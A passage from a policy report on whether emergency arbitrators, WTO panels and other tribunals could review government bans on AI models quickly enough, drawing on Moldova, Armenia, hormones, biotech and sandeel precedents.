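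Kompozit tried to enforce its order in Moldova's courts. On June 21, 2016, a week after the emergency arbitrator ruled, the Chișinău Court of Appeal refused. It held that enforcement would violate public policy because the central bank was protecting depositors and financial stability. It also held that arbitrators could not decide how a regulator should use its administrative powers. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal on July 27. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to an AI safety regulator.

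The airport dispute produced an order that lasted longer. Komaksavia, a company registered in Cyprus, claimed to own most of the business that ran Chișinău airport under a 49-year concession, which Moldova was trying to end. The first emergency arbitrator refused Komaksavia's requests in May 2020 for lack of evidence. Komaksavia applied again in July, and on August 2 a second arbitrator ordered Moldova not to end the concession over a disputed financial guarantee. The same arbitrator refused to suspend a new airport tax because a full tribunal could deal with it in time.

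The second arbitrator saw little risk to Moldova partly because the order would apply only until a full tribunal could consider the matter. The case reached a tribunal on September 9, but Moldova did not ask it to revoke the order until November 27. The tribunal ruled on March 22, 2021. By then the order had lasted 232 days, longer than a typical AI model generation.

In the SCC's *Procedural Order No. 4* (2021), the tribunal considered the request afresh, without presuming that the emergency arbitrator had been right. It revoked the emergency arbitrator's order because damages could probably compensate a shareholder for any loss. It also said that tribunals should be wary of intervening too dramatically at the start of a case, when the facts are still uncertain.

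Moldova had not ended the concession by then, but the order may have made no difference, because a separate case in the Moldovan courts was also delaying the termination. Komaksavia eventually lost because it had no protected investment, so the emergency arbitrator had protected a company with no right to the treaty's protection. Moldpres' *Chisinau airport's concession* reported that a Swedish appeals court upheld the decision against Komaksavia in February 2025.

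### Munshi and Mongolia

Mohammed Munshi, a British and Australian businessman, owned 11% of a company that mined coal in Mongolia. In 2017, a Mongolian court sentenced him to 11 years in prison for fraud. He planned to bring a claim against Mongolia under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy, and asked an emergency arbitrator to order his release in the meantime.

The application is dated January 19, 2018, but the SCC did not send it to Mongolia until January 31. It appointed Bernardo Cremades the same day, and he ruled on February 5. Mongolia did not respond. According to the SCC's *Award on Emergency Measures* (2018), Munshi said he had been denied essential medical treatment and could speak to his lawyers only through a partition, without pen or paper.

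Cremades accepted that Munshi's life and health were at serious risk but refused to order his release, because it would interfere with Mongolia's justice system and burden the state considerably. He did order Mongolia to give Munshi "reasonable access" to his lawyers, according to IAReporter's *Emergency arbitrator Bernardo Cremades orders Mongolian state*. It is unclear whether Mongolia complied. A full tribunal was later formed, according to UNCTAD's *Munshi v. Mongolia*, so Munshi could at least pursue his claim.

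### Karapetyan and Armenia's electricity grid

The most recent order concerns a much larger business, Electric Networks of Armenia (ENA), which distributes the country's electricity. Samvel Karapetyan, a Russia-based billionaire, and his family own ENA. In June 2025 the authorities arrested Karapetyan for "advocating the seizure of power". Days later the prime minister said the grid would soon be "returned to the people", according to Khachatryan (2025). Parliament then passed a law allowing the takeover.

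The family applied to the SCC on July 11 under Armenia's investment treaty with Cyprus, and Armenia took part in the proceedings. On July 22 the emergency arbitrator ordered Armenia not to enforce the new provisions against ENA and not to take any further steps toward a takeover, including changing the company's management or revoking its license. 301.am's *Samvel Karapetyan Wins International Arbitration Against Armenian Government Over ENA Takeover* reports that the arbitrator had "serious doubts" that Armenia had complied with the treaty. The arbitrator refused to order Karapetyan's release or a halt to legal proceedings against his group's managers and employees.

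The government said it respected interim measures in foreign arbitration, but that Armenian law and international agreements determined how they took effect. Karapetyan's side accused it of ignoring the order. The government-appointed temporary manager was still dismissing key employees and branch directors, according to ARKA's *Stockholm arbitration court confirms binding decision to ban expropriation of ENA*.

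On July 29 the family asked the emergency arbitrator to order Armenia to restore the earlier situation and report on its compliance. ARKA's *Emergency arbitrator rejects new claims of ENA shareholders* reported that the arbitrator refused on August 3, finding that these were new claims outside the arbitrator's powers.

The family then asked the full tribunal to find that Armenia had disobeyed the July order, restore ENA's license and its managers' powers, remove the temporary administrator and ban any forced sale. The tribunal rejected every request on December 24, according to the Armenian government's *Stockholm Arbitration Tribunal completely rejects all claims in Karapetyans' mediation* (2026). This is one side's summary and gives little of the tribunal's reasoning, but the requests indicate that ENA had lost its license and its managers their powers. The July order had not preserved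 the owners' control for even five months, and no Armenian court seems to have enforced it.

### Enforcement in Ukraine and elsewhere

Ukrainian courts have been more receptive than Moldova's. In January 2015 an emergency arbitrator made an award in favor of JKX, a British oil and gas company. Ukraine opposed enforcement, arguing that the SCC had no emergency procedure when Ukraine ratified the Energy Charter Treaty. A Ukrainian court answered that the award complied with the rules in force when JKX applied.

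Ukraine used the same argument against a 2019 decision in favor of VEB.RF, a Russian state development corporation, and lost again. It also complained that its five days to respond had fallen on non-working days. Ukraine's Supreme Court rejected this because the emergency arbitrator had extended the deadline at Ukraine's request. Wolters Kluwer reports these rulings but not whether Ukraine then complied with the arbitrators' orders.

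An investor could try to enforce an emergency order in another country's courts. Most countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards, but it is unsettled whether an emergency order counts as an award. Singapore and Hong Kong have changed their laws to make such orders enforceable. Svetlicinii reported in 2018 that French and Australian courts had taken the opposite view.

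Even a willing foreign court could do little about a ban, because only the government that imposed it, or that government's own courts, can lift it.

### Did governments agree to this?

Most investment treaties that refer to the SCC's rules are older than its emergency procedure. Governments have argued that they could not have agreed to a procedure that did not yet exist, and that emergency arbitration is a new kind of proceeding rather than a minor revision of the old rules.

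The issue came up in four of the ten cases from 2014 to 2019, and all four arbitrators ruled against the government. The treaties mentioned the SCC's rules without specifying an edition, and the governments knew that investors might rely on their offers to arbitrate many years later. In *Evrobalt*, the arbitrator noted that Russia and Moldova could have fixed the edition by adding "a few words" to their treaty.

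This is a reasonable reading of the treaties, but other institutions have been more cautious. When UNCITRAL revised its arbitration rules in 2010, it did not presume that the new version would apply when an investor accepts an offer to arbitrate in an older treaty. Wolters Kluwer's *Emergency Arbitrators in Investment Treaty Disputes*, written in 2015, calls that distinction sensible and suggests that the SCC consider it. Patricia Shaughnessy, a member of the SCC's board, acknowledged in 2010 that applying the procedure to earlier agreements "may test the limits of consent".

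Many treaties require a settlement period, often six months, before arbitration, and it is disputed whether investors can apply for emergency relief before that period ends. Every emergency arbitrator who considered the question found that they could. Hobér thought it would be unfair to make TSIKInvest wait while it lost its shares, and the arbitrators in *Evrobalt* and *Kompozit* saw no point in waiting because Moldova had refused to negotiate or suspend its decision.

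These rulings help an investor get an emergency order but create a problem for the main case. TSIKInvest notified Moldova of the dispute on March 31, 2014, so the treaty's six-month waiting period ran until the end of September. To keep its emergency order in force, it had to start the main arbitration by May 29, four months too early. Svetlicinii points out that the emergency decisions don't resolve this conflict. An investor that meets the SCC's deadline can still face an objection that it sued too soon.

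### Can a state defend itself in five days?

A government may need several days to get the application to the right official. Small governments may have few lawyers who work in English, and public procurement rules can make it hard to hire outside counsel within a week. A company, by contrast, can spend months preparing its application.

According to Wolters Kluwer's 2026 review, Georgia, Poland and Armenia all took part and made substantive arguments, and arbitrators were generally flexible about deadlines. Lowther and Hummelmose describe a treaty case, evidently Karapetyan's, in which the two sides filed 115 pages of submissions and 222 exhibits before the order. The case took so much work that the SCC raised an emergency arbitrator's fee for the first time.

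But governments that were able to respond are a poor guide to those that did not. Moldova, Mongolia and Benin each did not respond in at least one case, and it is often unclear whether they chose not to or could not organize a defense in time. A government that does respond may still not defend itself fully. In the second Komaksavia case, Moldova filed its answer two days late and offered only general objections, so the arbitrator had little besides the company's account.

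More time would reduce this problem without making the procedure useless. Emergency arbitrators at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris have 15 days to issue an order. If the SCC also allowed 15 days, an order would still come well within one AI model generation, though it might come too late for an 18-day shutdown like Fable 5's.

### Should one arbitrator suspend a public measure?

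Emergency arbitrators have suspended recent legislation, administrative decisions and court proceedings, and have stopped governments from ending concessions. Wolters Kluwer regards cases such as Munshi's as evidence that these arbitrators also respect a state's essential powers. The review still advises caution, because a government's mistake during a rushed procedure could have serious consequences for the public.

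The SCC's rules let an arbitrator make an order conditional on the investor providing a deposit or guarantee, which could cover the government's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. None of the ten arbitrators from 2014 to 2019 required one. Money would also be little help if the order had allowed a bank to fail or a dangerous product onto the market.

A national court can often act just as quickly and knows the local law. Moldova's central bank has three working days to answer a request to suspend one of its decisions, and the court then has five days to rule. A Swedish court suspended the ban on Huawei's 5G equipment four days after the company sued. National judges may favor their own government, as investors often fear, but when they suspend a measure, the regulator has to obey.

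### Why few AI companies could use it

Few treaties offer this route. Pirozhkin counts 61 bilateral investment treaties that let investors use the SCC's arbitration rules, out of more than 2,500 investment treaties worldwide. The Energy Charter Treaty also allows this, but only for energy investments.

Most investment claims proceed under ICSID or UNCITRAL rules, which do not provide for emergency arbitrators. At ICSID, the obstacle is partly the founding convention, which lets the tribunal recommend interim measures but does not mention anyone who could act before the tribunal exists. Every member state would have to ratify an amendment to the convention. The UNCITRAL rules are designed to work without a permanent institution, so a case may have no secretariat that could appoint an arbitrator overnight.

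The ICC has a secretariat and an emergency procedure, but the procedure is open only to signatories of the arbitration agreement and their successors. An investor relying on a treaty between two governments has not signed such an agreement, so it cannot use the procedure. The Singapore International Arbitration Centre's investment rules allow emergency arbitrators only if both sides have expressly agreed to them. China's main arbitration commission, CIETAC, also has an emergency procedure, but there are no reported decisions against governments under the Singapore or CIETAC rules.

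Some investors could argue that a most-favored-nation clause lets them borrow SCC arbitration from another of the host state's treaties. The Swedish Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 makes this argument more plausible. But an emergency arbitrator would have to accept it within days, and a full tribunal could later reject it.

A developer contracting with a government can get access to an emergency arbitrator more simply, without any treaty, by writing SCC or ICC arbitration into the contract. This would help if the government tried to cancel the contract, but probably not if a regulator banned the model for everyone else.

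To challenge a ban on public use, the developer would still need a treaty that covers its investment and allows SCC arbitration. Huawei brought its treaty claim against Sweden at ICSID, so no emergency arbitrator was available.

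## Whether a tribunal could judge AI safety evidence in time

A full tribunal has to decide whether the government was entitled to restrict the model, while an emergency arbitrator only has to decide whether a claim looks plausible. The full decision can require weighing test results that experts dispute. Two of the best-known WTO cases involving disputed science took more than three years each. A dispute over a British ban on sandeel fishing, which arbitrators heard on a stricter timetable, took about one year.

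### The questions a panel would ask

A WTO panel would first have to decide whether the restricted model is a good or a service. The TBT Agreement covers only goods, but Azevedo notes that the AI Act, which the EU notified in 2021, covers AI systems whether or not they are part of a physical product.

If the dispute concerned a model that people use over the internet, the panel would probably turn to the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) and the defending government's list of sectors it had agreed to open. Most governments wrote these lists in the 1990s and did not mention AI, but a panel could still read them to include it. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's promise to let foreign companies distribute sound recordings covered music sold online. A complainant could similarly argue that a promise on data processing covers a language model.

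The answer to this first question could have ended a case about the June 2026 order. WTO rules forbid most bans on exporting goods, but the services agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers, not foreign customers. If using Fable 5 from abroad was a service, Britain and Canada would have had few grounds for a complaint.

The panel would then ask whether the measure discriminates. Under the TBT Agreement, a rule may burden foreign products more than similar domestic ones only if the difference stems entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. In 2012 the Appellate Body applied this test to an American ban on flavored cigarettes. The ban covered clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol ones, which were mostly American. The United States lost because both flavors make it easier for young people to start smoking. A government that banned a foreign model but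 spared a domestic one with the same abilities would have a similar problem. The panel would need to know whether the two models were about equally capable, but not exactly how dangerous they were.

Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement also forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. Panels consider how much a rule contributes to its objective, how much trade it blocks and how serious the harm would be without it. They then usually compare the rule with milder alternatives proposed by the complainant. An alternative counts only if it is reasonably available and gives as much protection. The alternative to an AI ban might be a better classifier or a release limited to vetted users. The complainant must show that the alternative would work as well, so a lack of evidence about new safeguards favors the government that imposed the ban.

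A government can make its defense easier by invoking the TBT Agreement's presumption in favor of rules that follow international standards. Australia tried to invoke it for its plain packaging law, relying on guidelines adopted under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. According to Azevedo, the panel rejected the argument because the guidelines did not set product requirements "for common and repeated use". The main international committee on AI standards had published 31 standards by 2024, but Azevedo describes them as largely guidelines that leave national lawmakers wide discretion. A government that relied on them could fail as Australia did.

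If a measure breaks the main rules on goods or services, the government can still invoke the general exceptions, for instance by showing that the measure is necessary to protect human life or public order. The government must also avoid unjustifiable discrimination, and the United States lost on this condition when Antigua challenged its gambling restrictions. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the restrictions were necessary to protect public morals and public order, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

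### Acting before the evidence is complete

The TBT Agreement has no specific rule for measures that a government takes before the science is complete. The WTO's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, has one. That rule does not apply to AI, but a panel might borrow its reasoning, and governments could copy it into an AI treaty.

Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires a government to base its safety measures on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure without a full assessment on four conditions:

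- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government relies on the pertinent information it does have.
- It seeks the additional information it needs.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

WTO judges treat evidence as insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Disagreement among scientists is not enough.

An emergency order against a newly released model could meet these conditions if the government tested the model promptly and lifted or confirmed the order soon afterward. A ban that ran for years while the government gathered no new evidence would fail the last two.

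### Hormones in beef

The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones, and in 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the ban. In a later report, the Appellate Body recalled that the EC's studies showed a general risk of cancer but did not address "the particular kind of risk here at stake". However, the EC did not have to prove a minimum measurable risk, and it could consider factors that laboratories cannot quantify. By this reasoning, a study showing that language models can help hackers would not justify banning a particular model. But a government with evidence about that model would not have to calculate the probability of a disaster.

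An arbitrator gave the EC 15 months to comply. The EC kept its hormone ban and commissioned 17 scientific studies. Arbitrators put US losses at $116.8 million a year, and in July 1999 the United States retaliated with 100% duties on a range of European goods. In 2003 the EC made the ban on one hormone permanent and the ban on the other five provisional while it looked for better evidence.

The EC filed a new case in November 2004, arguing that it had now complied and that the retaliation should stop. The panel first met the parties in September 2005. It consulted six scientists and three international organizations, and the United States commented on their answers (USTR, *Comments of the United States on the Responses of the Scientific Experts*, 2006). The hearing with the experts was on September 27–28, 2006, a year after the first meeting (WTO, 2006). The panel later attributed its delay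 partly to the complexity of the science and the difficulty of scheduling that hearing (USTR, *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*).

In March 2008 the panel ruled that the science did not support the ban. The Appellate Body reversed those findings in October, partly because the panel had relied on which scientific views its experts preferred instead of asking whether the EC's conclusions had a respectable scientific basis. It also found that the panel had treated the EC unfairly by appointing two experts who had taken part in the work of an international committee whose assessments of the hormones the EC disputed. The Appellate Body could not complete the scientific analysis itself, so after 47 months the two sides still had no ruling on whether the ban was lawful. They settled in 2009, when the EU agreed to import more hormone-free beef and kept its ban.

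### A freeze on approving biotech crops

A dispute over genetically modified crops is closer to a freeze on AI deployment. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the EC had stopped approving biotech products and that several member states had banned products the EC had already approved. The EC denied there was a freeze. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, consider the case a harder test of WTO dispute settlement than any before it.

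The WTO's Director-General chose the panelists in March 2004. That August, the panel expected to give the parties its final report by the end of March 2005. The panel then postponed that date five times, finally to mid-May 2006 (WTO, 2006). The report became public on September 29, 2006, more than 40 months after the complaint.

Scientific advice caused part of the delay. The panel needed time to find experts, who then produced "a vast amount of material", according to its notice reprinted in Times Higher Education's *WTO ruling on EU's regulation of approval and marketing of biotech products*. The panel also cited staff shortages and the number of products in dispute. But when it postponed the report in November 2004, it gave more weight to a joint request by all four parties for extra time.

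The panel found that the EC had frozen approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, when the panel was set up, and that this had caused "undue delays" in its approval procedures. It found such delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It did not decide whether the crops were safe. The EC had started approving products again in May 2004, more than two years before the panel ruled on the freeze.

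The national bans failed for another reason. The panel thought there was enough evidence for a risk assessment, but none of the bans was based on one, according to InforMEA, an information service on environmental treaties.

The TBT Agreement similarly requires governments to complete conformity tests as quickly as possible. If a government held up an AI product without explanation, a complainant could use this rule without proving that the product was safe. That should make the case quicker, although the biotech panel still had to examine how each application was handled, which took time.

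### The sandeel arbitration

Sandeel are small fish that puffins and other seabirds eat. On March 26, 2024, the United Kingdom closed the English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to sandeel fishing. The ban applied to every boat, but the UK had not given its own boats any sandeel quota since 2021, so the EU's fleet bore the loss. Danish fishers held 96% of the EU's quota, according to *Fishing in Uncharted Waters* (Howe, Bruc and Maltese Zuffo, 2025).

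The EU challenged the ban under its post-Brexit trade agreement with the UK, which sets its own time limits for arbitration. The dates come from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025).

| Step | Date | Days since the tribunal was formed |
|---|---|---|
| EU requests consultations | April 16, 2024 | |
| EU requests arbitration | October 25, 2024 | |
| Tribunal formed | November 18, 2024 | 0 |
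| EU's written case | December 9, 2024 | 21 |
| UK's written case | January 9, 2025 | 52 |
| Hearing | January 28–30, 2025 | 71–73 |
| Final written replies | February 10, 2025 | 84 |
| Interim report | March 27, 2025 | 129 |
| Ruling | April 28, 2025 | 161 |

The interim report was due after 100 days. The tribunal missed that deadline because of the complexity of the case and the amount of material, which included 293 exhibits from the UK alone. But it met the agreement's absolute limit of 130 days with a day to spare. The outer limit for the ruling was 160 days. The last day fell on a Sunday, and the tribunal ruled on the Monday.

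The agreement halves the limits if the tribunal accepts that a case is urgent. An AI dispute could then take about four months: 20 days of consultations, 24 days to form the tribunal (as in the sandeel case), and 80 days to reach a ruling. That is within the life of many AI models. But the tribunal would have to read the same amount of evidence in half the time, and no tribunal has yet used the urgent track for a scientific dispute.

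The sandeel tribunal saved time by not appointing its own scientific experts, and left the scientific arguments to the two governments. It asked whether the advice behind the ban was objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous, and whether there was a "rational or objective relationship" between the advice and the ban. It did not try to decide which side had the better science. The EU could win by showing either that better advice was available or that the UK's advice was clearly and seriously flawed, and it chose to argue the second.

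The main argument was about a computer model of the North Sea ecosystem. Scientists advising the British government had updated an older, peer-reviewed version to predict how the ban would affect seabirds and other predators. They assumed that 58% of the sandeel catch came from UK waters. The EU objected that this left out Norwegian catches and that the true share was 39%. The tribunal said it did not have enough information to assess the effect of the 58% figure properly. But the scientists had also run the model with a share of 38% and still predicted benefits for predators. Howe and colleagues explain that the EU lost this claim because it had not shown that the errors made a material difference to the advice.

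The ban on fishing in English waters still broke the agreement because British ministers had not properly considered its cost to EU fishers during a transition period in which the agreement gave those fishers access. The tribunal upheld Scotland's ban because the Scottish government had weighed costs and benefits adequately. Howe and colleagues point out that the UK could keep the English ban if it followed a better decision-making process. In its *Government response*, the UK government promised to work in good faith toward compliance.

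The UK had also argued that precaution would justify the ban even if the science was inadequate. The tribunal accepted the science, so it did not have to decide this. But the UK conceded during the hearing that a government could not rely on precaution in good faith if it had deliberately avoided readily available information. On that reasoning, a government that refused a developer's offer to let it test a model would have a weak claim to be acting out of precaution.

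### National security as a defense

A government may prefer to avoid these tests by invoking a security exception. The GATT, the WTO's main agreement on goods, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms and military supplies, or is taken in a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The services agreement has a similar exception.

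A panel first ruled on the security exception in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. In September 2016 Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel could not review a decision about its security. In April 2019 the panel rejected that argument but ruled in Russia's favor.

The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found that the conflict between the two countries since 2014 qualified. It let Russia largely define its own essential security interests, as long as Russia acted in good faith, and checked only whether the restrictions were plausibly connected to those interests. The panel added that the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more specifically a government has to explain the interest at stake.

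The United States maintains that the words "which it considers" leave the whole decision to the government, and that a panel can therefore only record that a member has invoked the exception. Panels rejected this position in December 2022, in cases over American steel and aluminum tariffs and origin labels for goods from Hong Kong. The panel in the Hong Kong case found that tensions with China were not serious enough to count as an emergency.

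Under the reasoning in the Russian case, a government could not end an AI case just by citing security. The order against Fable 5 cut off users in allied countries as well as in China, so it would be hard to connect to an emergency. The government might have a stronger argument under the exception for arms, since David Sacks described the bypassed model as a cyber weapon. No panel has decided whether that exception covers a general-purpose AI model.

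A government could instead argue national security under the TBT Agreement. It would then have to show some evidence and let the tribunal compare its measure with milder alternatives. The United States is unlikely to do this, because it can block a ruling against it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

### Evidence that the other side may not see

AI safety evidence can be secret because it comes from intelligence agencies, contains a developer's trade secrets, or would reveal to attackers how to bypass a model's safeguards. WTO rules allow a government to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Appellate Body held in 1999 that panels may draw conclusions against a party that refuses to provide information. It is unclear whether they could do so when a government withholds information under the security rule.

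Tribunals can keep evidence from the public. In the sandeel case, the two governments had seven days to identify confidential parts of the ruling and 14 days to agree on a redacted version, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025). But both governments could read the full text. In an AI dispute, the defendant might most want to hide the evidence from the opposing government.

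British courts sometimes let a security-cleared lawyer see secret evidence and argue on behalf of a party that cannot see it. A trade tribunal could do the same with a lawyer and a technical expert acceptable to both sides. Without some such arrangement, secret test results would have difficulty meeting the sandeel tribunal's requirement that scientific advice be open to scrutiny and corroboration.

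### Models that change and experts with ties

A panel normally judges a measure as it stood when the panel was set up, but an AI model's safeguards can change within weeks, as Fable 5's did. The sandeel tribunal dealt with a milder form of this problem. An international group of scientists had given the 2015 version of the ecosystem model an official mark of quality, but the tribunal saw no evidence that the mark still applied once the data changed. A judge would likewise have to decide how far tests of one version of an AI model apply to the next.

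Under the TBT Agreement, when a product changes after certification, the authorities may retest it only as far as necessary to be confident that it still meets the requirements. The agreement also forbids governments from keeping a rule once the circumstances behind it no longer exist. These provisions suit a model whose developer has fixed a flaw. However, a small change to an AI system can affect its behavior in unexpected ways, so the necessary retesting could still be extensive.

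Independent experts would be hard to find. Many people who understand advanced models work for the developers, receive funding from them or work for government institutes. In the June dispute, the American government's testers belonged to the department that had issued the order. After the hormones case, a losing party could use such ties to attack the ruling. A tribunal could save time by keeping a list of experts who had already declared their interests, but some declarations would be out of date within months because people in this industry often change jobs.

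### How fast government evaluators work

Government testers can work much faster than judges. Weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model could break into the institute's hardest simulated network.

A tribunal could use such a result, but it would need to know more. The institute had tested the model under favorable conditions with its safeguards off, while a dispute over a ban would probably concern the public version, which has them on. The tribunal would also have to decide whether banning that version would reduce the danger if attackers could use a similar model instead.

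Fast testing could shorten how long a government can rely on precaution. If evaluators can assess a new model within weeks, a government can hardly argue after six months that it lacks the evidence for a risk assessment. This would not hold for dangers that are hard to test, such as a model evading human control in circumstances that evaluators cannot reproduce.

A tribunal could ask an evaluator to answer a few factual questions and leave the legal ones to the judges. In June, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to check whether other models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. An independent institute could have repeated that comparison. The institute would have to come from a country with no stake in the dispute, which would rule out the British institute in a case brought by or against Britain.

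### Full review or a narrow check

In a full review, the tribunal would examine how dangerous the model is, how much the restriction reduces the danger and whether a milder measure would work as well. It should not simply substitute its own scientific judgment for the government's. Howe and colleagues note that, under the Appellate Body's approach in the hormones case, a government may rely on a minority scientific opinion if that opinion is reputable and methodologically sound. But testing the methods and comparing alternatives can still require experts, several rounds of written answers and a long hearing.

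A tribunal applying a narrow check would leave most of those questions to the government and answer three simpler ones. Did the government act in good faith, or did it mention safety only after someone complained? Did it give reasons that connect its evidence to the restriction? Did it treat equally capable models alike, whoever made them?

Each question has some precedent. The panel in the Russian case looked for good faith and a plausible connection, and the sandeel tribunal examined the reasoning behind the bans. The United States lost the gambling and clove cigarette cases mainly because it had treated similar domestic products or services better. Judges could answer the first two questions largely from documents, and an evaluator could help with the third.

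Even a narrow check would need deadlines like those in the EU–UK agreement to be fast. The Russian case took 31 months, even though it involved no scientific experts. With a narrow check and such deadlines, a ruling within three or four months seems possible, provided the government hands over its reasons at the start. In the June case, Commerce would have had to give the tribunal its reasons or risk losing.

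The narrow check would catch careless restrictions more easily than well-disguised ones. A government with good lawyers could write plausible reasons for a protectionist ban, and if it lost, it could reissue the ban with a better explanation. The consistency question would be harder to evade, because the government would have to restrict its own companies' models too. But it would give foreign suppliers little help if the country restricting them had no comparable model of its own.

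Governments acting in a real emergency might also fail the check because they had no time to write down their reasons. A tribunal could accept a short explanation at first and require a fuller one within, say, 30 days. It could also reserve full review for standing rules, which last long enough for a slower ruling to be useful. The developer of a single banned model would then get a quick answer on whether the government had acted fairly, but no independent judgment on whether the model was safe, so the ban would remain if the government was honest and consistent but wrong about the danger.

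## What interim relief would be workable

Even a narrow check leaves users without the model for three or four months. A tribunal could help them only by issuing an order before it decides the case. WTO panels cannot do this, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and US courts have both done it against governments that cited security concerns. The United States and Mexico have tried another approach, in which one government puts financial pressure on a single factory while a complaint is open.

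### The gap at the WTO

The Dispute Settlement Understanding gives panels no power to suspend a measure while they examine it. An importing government, however, can charge provisional duties while it is still investigating whether goods are dumped or subsidized.

In October 2002 Mexico proposed similar protection for complainants. It estimated in the WTO's *Negotiations on Improvements and Clarifications of the Dispute Settlement Understanding* (2002) that a complaining country lost almost $370 million in an average case between the establishment of the panel and the first permitted retaliation. Under the proposal, a complainant facing damage that would be hard to repair could have the panel ask the other government to suspend its measure temporarily. If that government did not do so within about a month, the panel could, in exceptional cases, let the complainant take its own preventive measures.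 The complainant would owe compensation if those measures turned out to be excessive.

The proposal went into negotiations that ministers had opened at Doha in 2001. CUTS Geneva (2023), a trade policy group, counts these as the second of three attempts since 1994 to revise the dispute rules. None has produced an amendment, because every member has to agree.

In July 2007 Mexico made a smaller request. The WTO's *Improvements and Clarifications of the Dispute Settlement Understanding* (2007) proposes only earlier compensation, in cash for developing countries. Mexico explained that proposals to make retaliation easier had not won consensus, partly because some members thought only a few countries could use retaliation effectively. It did not explain why it had dropped interim orders, but the same objection applies to them, since the complainant's preventive measures would have been a form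 of retaliation.

Mexico's interim order would have come too late for an AI model. Only a panel could issue it, and complainants usually wait nearly nine months for a full panel. The defendant's grace period would add another month. Retaliation would not then help a Canadian developer who wanted the model back. A faster procedure needs a judge who is already appointed when the complaint is filed.

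### Ships held in port

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, has 21 elected judges and two fast procedures.

When a coastal state detains a foreign ship, usually over illegal fishing, the ship's flag state can apply for its prompt release after ten days. As ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews* sets out, the judges give the application priority over other cases and hold a hearing within 15 days. The detaining state can respond until 96 hours before the hearing, where each side normally gets one day to speak. The judges rule within 14 days of the hearing.

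The judges can keep to a month because they decide only whether the coastal state must release the ship for a reasonable bond and, if so, how much the bond should be. They do not decide whether the arrest was lawful. In 2004 they set a bond of €308,770 for the *Juno Trader*, which Guinea-Bissau was holding.

Governments have taken longer to comply than the judges took to rule. In the first case, Guinea released the *Saiga* 80 days after the shipowner's side posted the bond. Translation problems and disagreement over how to carry out the judgment caused part of the delay. Flag states filed nine applications between 1997 and 2007 and have hardly used the procedure since.

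An AI tribunal could copy this timetable, but the bond would work poorly for AI bans. It guarantees that a shipowner will pay a fine for something the ship has already done, whereas an AI ban is meant to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. In the *Volga* case of 2002, Australia demanded extra security against future illegal fishing, but the judges refused to accept it as part of a bond. An AI treaty would have to expressly authorize conditions on future behavior.

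Interim relief would also have to stop governments from avoiding it by making a quick final decision. In the *Tomimaru* case of 2007, a Russian court had already confiscated the ship, so the judges found nothing left to release, although they warned against confiscation in "unjustified haste". A government could similarly rush to make a temporary AI ban permanent.

The other procedure, provisional measures, is closer to an injunction. ITLOS can order them while the governments are still choosing arbitrators for the main case. Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels and 24 servicemen in November 2018. Ukraine started arbitration the following spring, waited the required two weeks, and applied to ITLOS for provisional measures on April 16, 2019. ITLOS's *Case concerning the detention of three Ukrainian naval vessels* records a hearing on May 10 and an order on May 25, 39 days after the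 request.

Russia skipped the hearing but sent a memorandum. It argued that the dispute concerned military activities, which it had excluded from the tribunal's jurisdiction. The judges thought the dispute looked, at first sight, more like one about law enforcement, and ordered Russia to release the ships and men immediately. An emergency judge in an AI case would have to make a similarly quick decision about a security exception.

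Russia sent the men home in a prisoner exchange 105 days after the order and returned the ships that November. The order probably deserves little credit for either.

### A complaint about one factory

The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a "rapid response" procedure for workers who cannot organize freely. If a union complains about a factory in Mexico, the American government has 30 days to decide whether to take up the case. When it asks Mexico for a review, it can immediately suspend the final settlement of customs accounts on the factory's goods. The goods keep crossing the border, but the importer may owe more duty on them later. Mexico has 10 days to decide whether to investigate, and must finish any investigation within 45 days of the request. If the governments disagree, three panelists from a standing list can inspect the factory, and they should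 decide within 30 days of the inspection.

The first case, in May 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao. After 57 days, the two governments agreed on a remedy that included a new vote by the workers on their contract. By early 2025 the United States had used the procedure more than 30 times. The first dispute to reach a panel, over the San Martín mine, took eight months from the panel request. The panel found that it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not rule on the workers' rights. The procedure has therefore been fast mostly because of negotiation under pressure.

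Much of that pressure exists because the complaint names one workplace. A company can change what happens there without waiting for a new law, just as a developer can change one model's safeguards. The customs hold is also worth copying where the concern is money or consumer protection. A government could let a foreign AI service keep operating while withholding part of its revenue until an investigation ended. Withholding revenue would do little to protect against a model that might help someone build a weapon.

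The procedure favors the United States, because Mexico can invoke it only against American workplaces already under an order from the US labor board. Mexico accepted those terms as part of an agreement that protected its access to the American market, but few AI powers would accept similar terms from a rival.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

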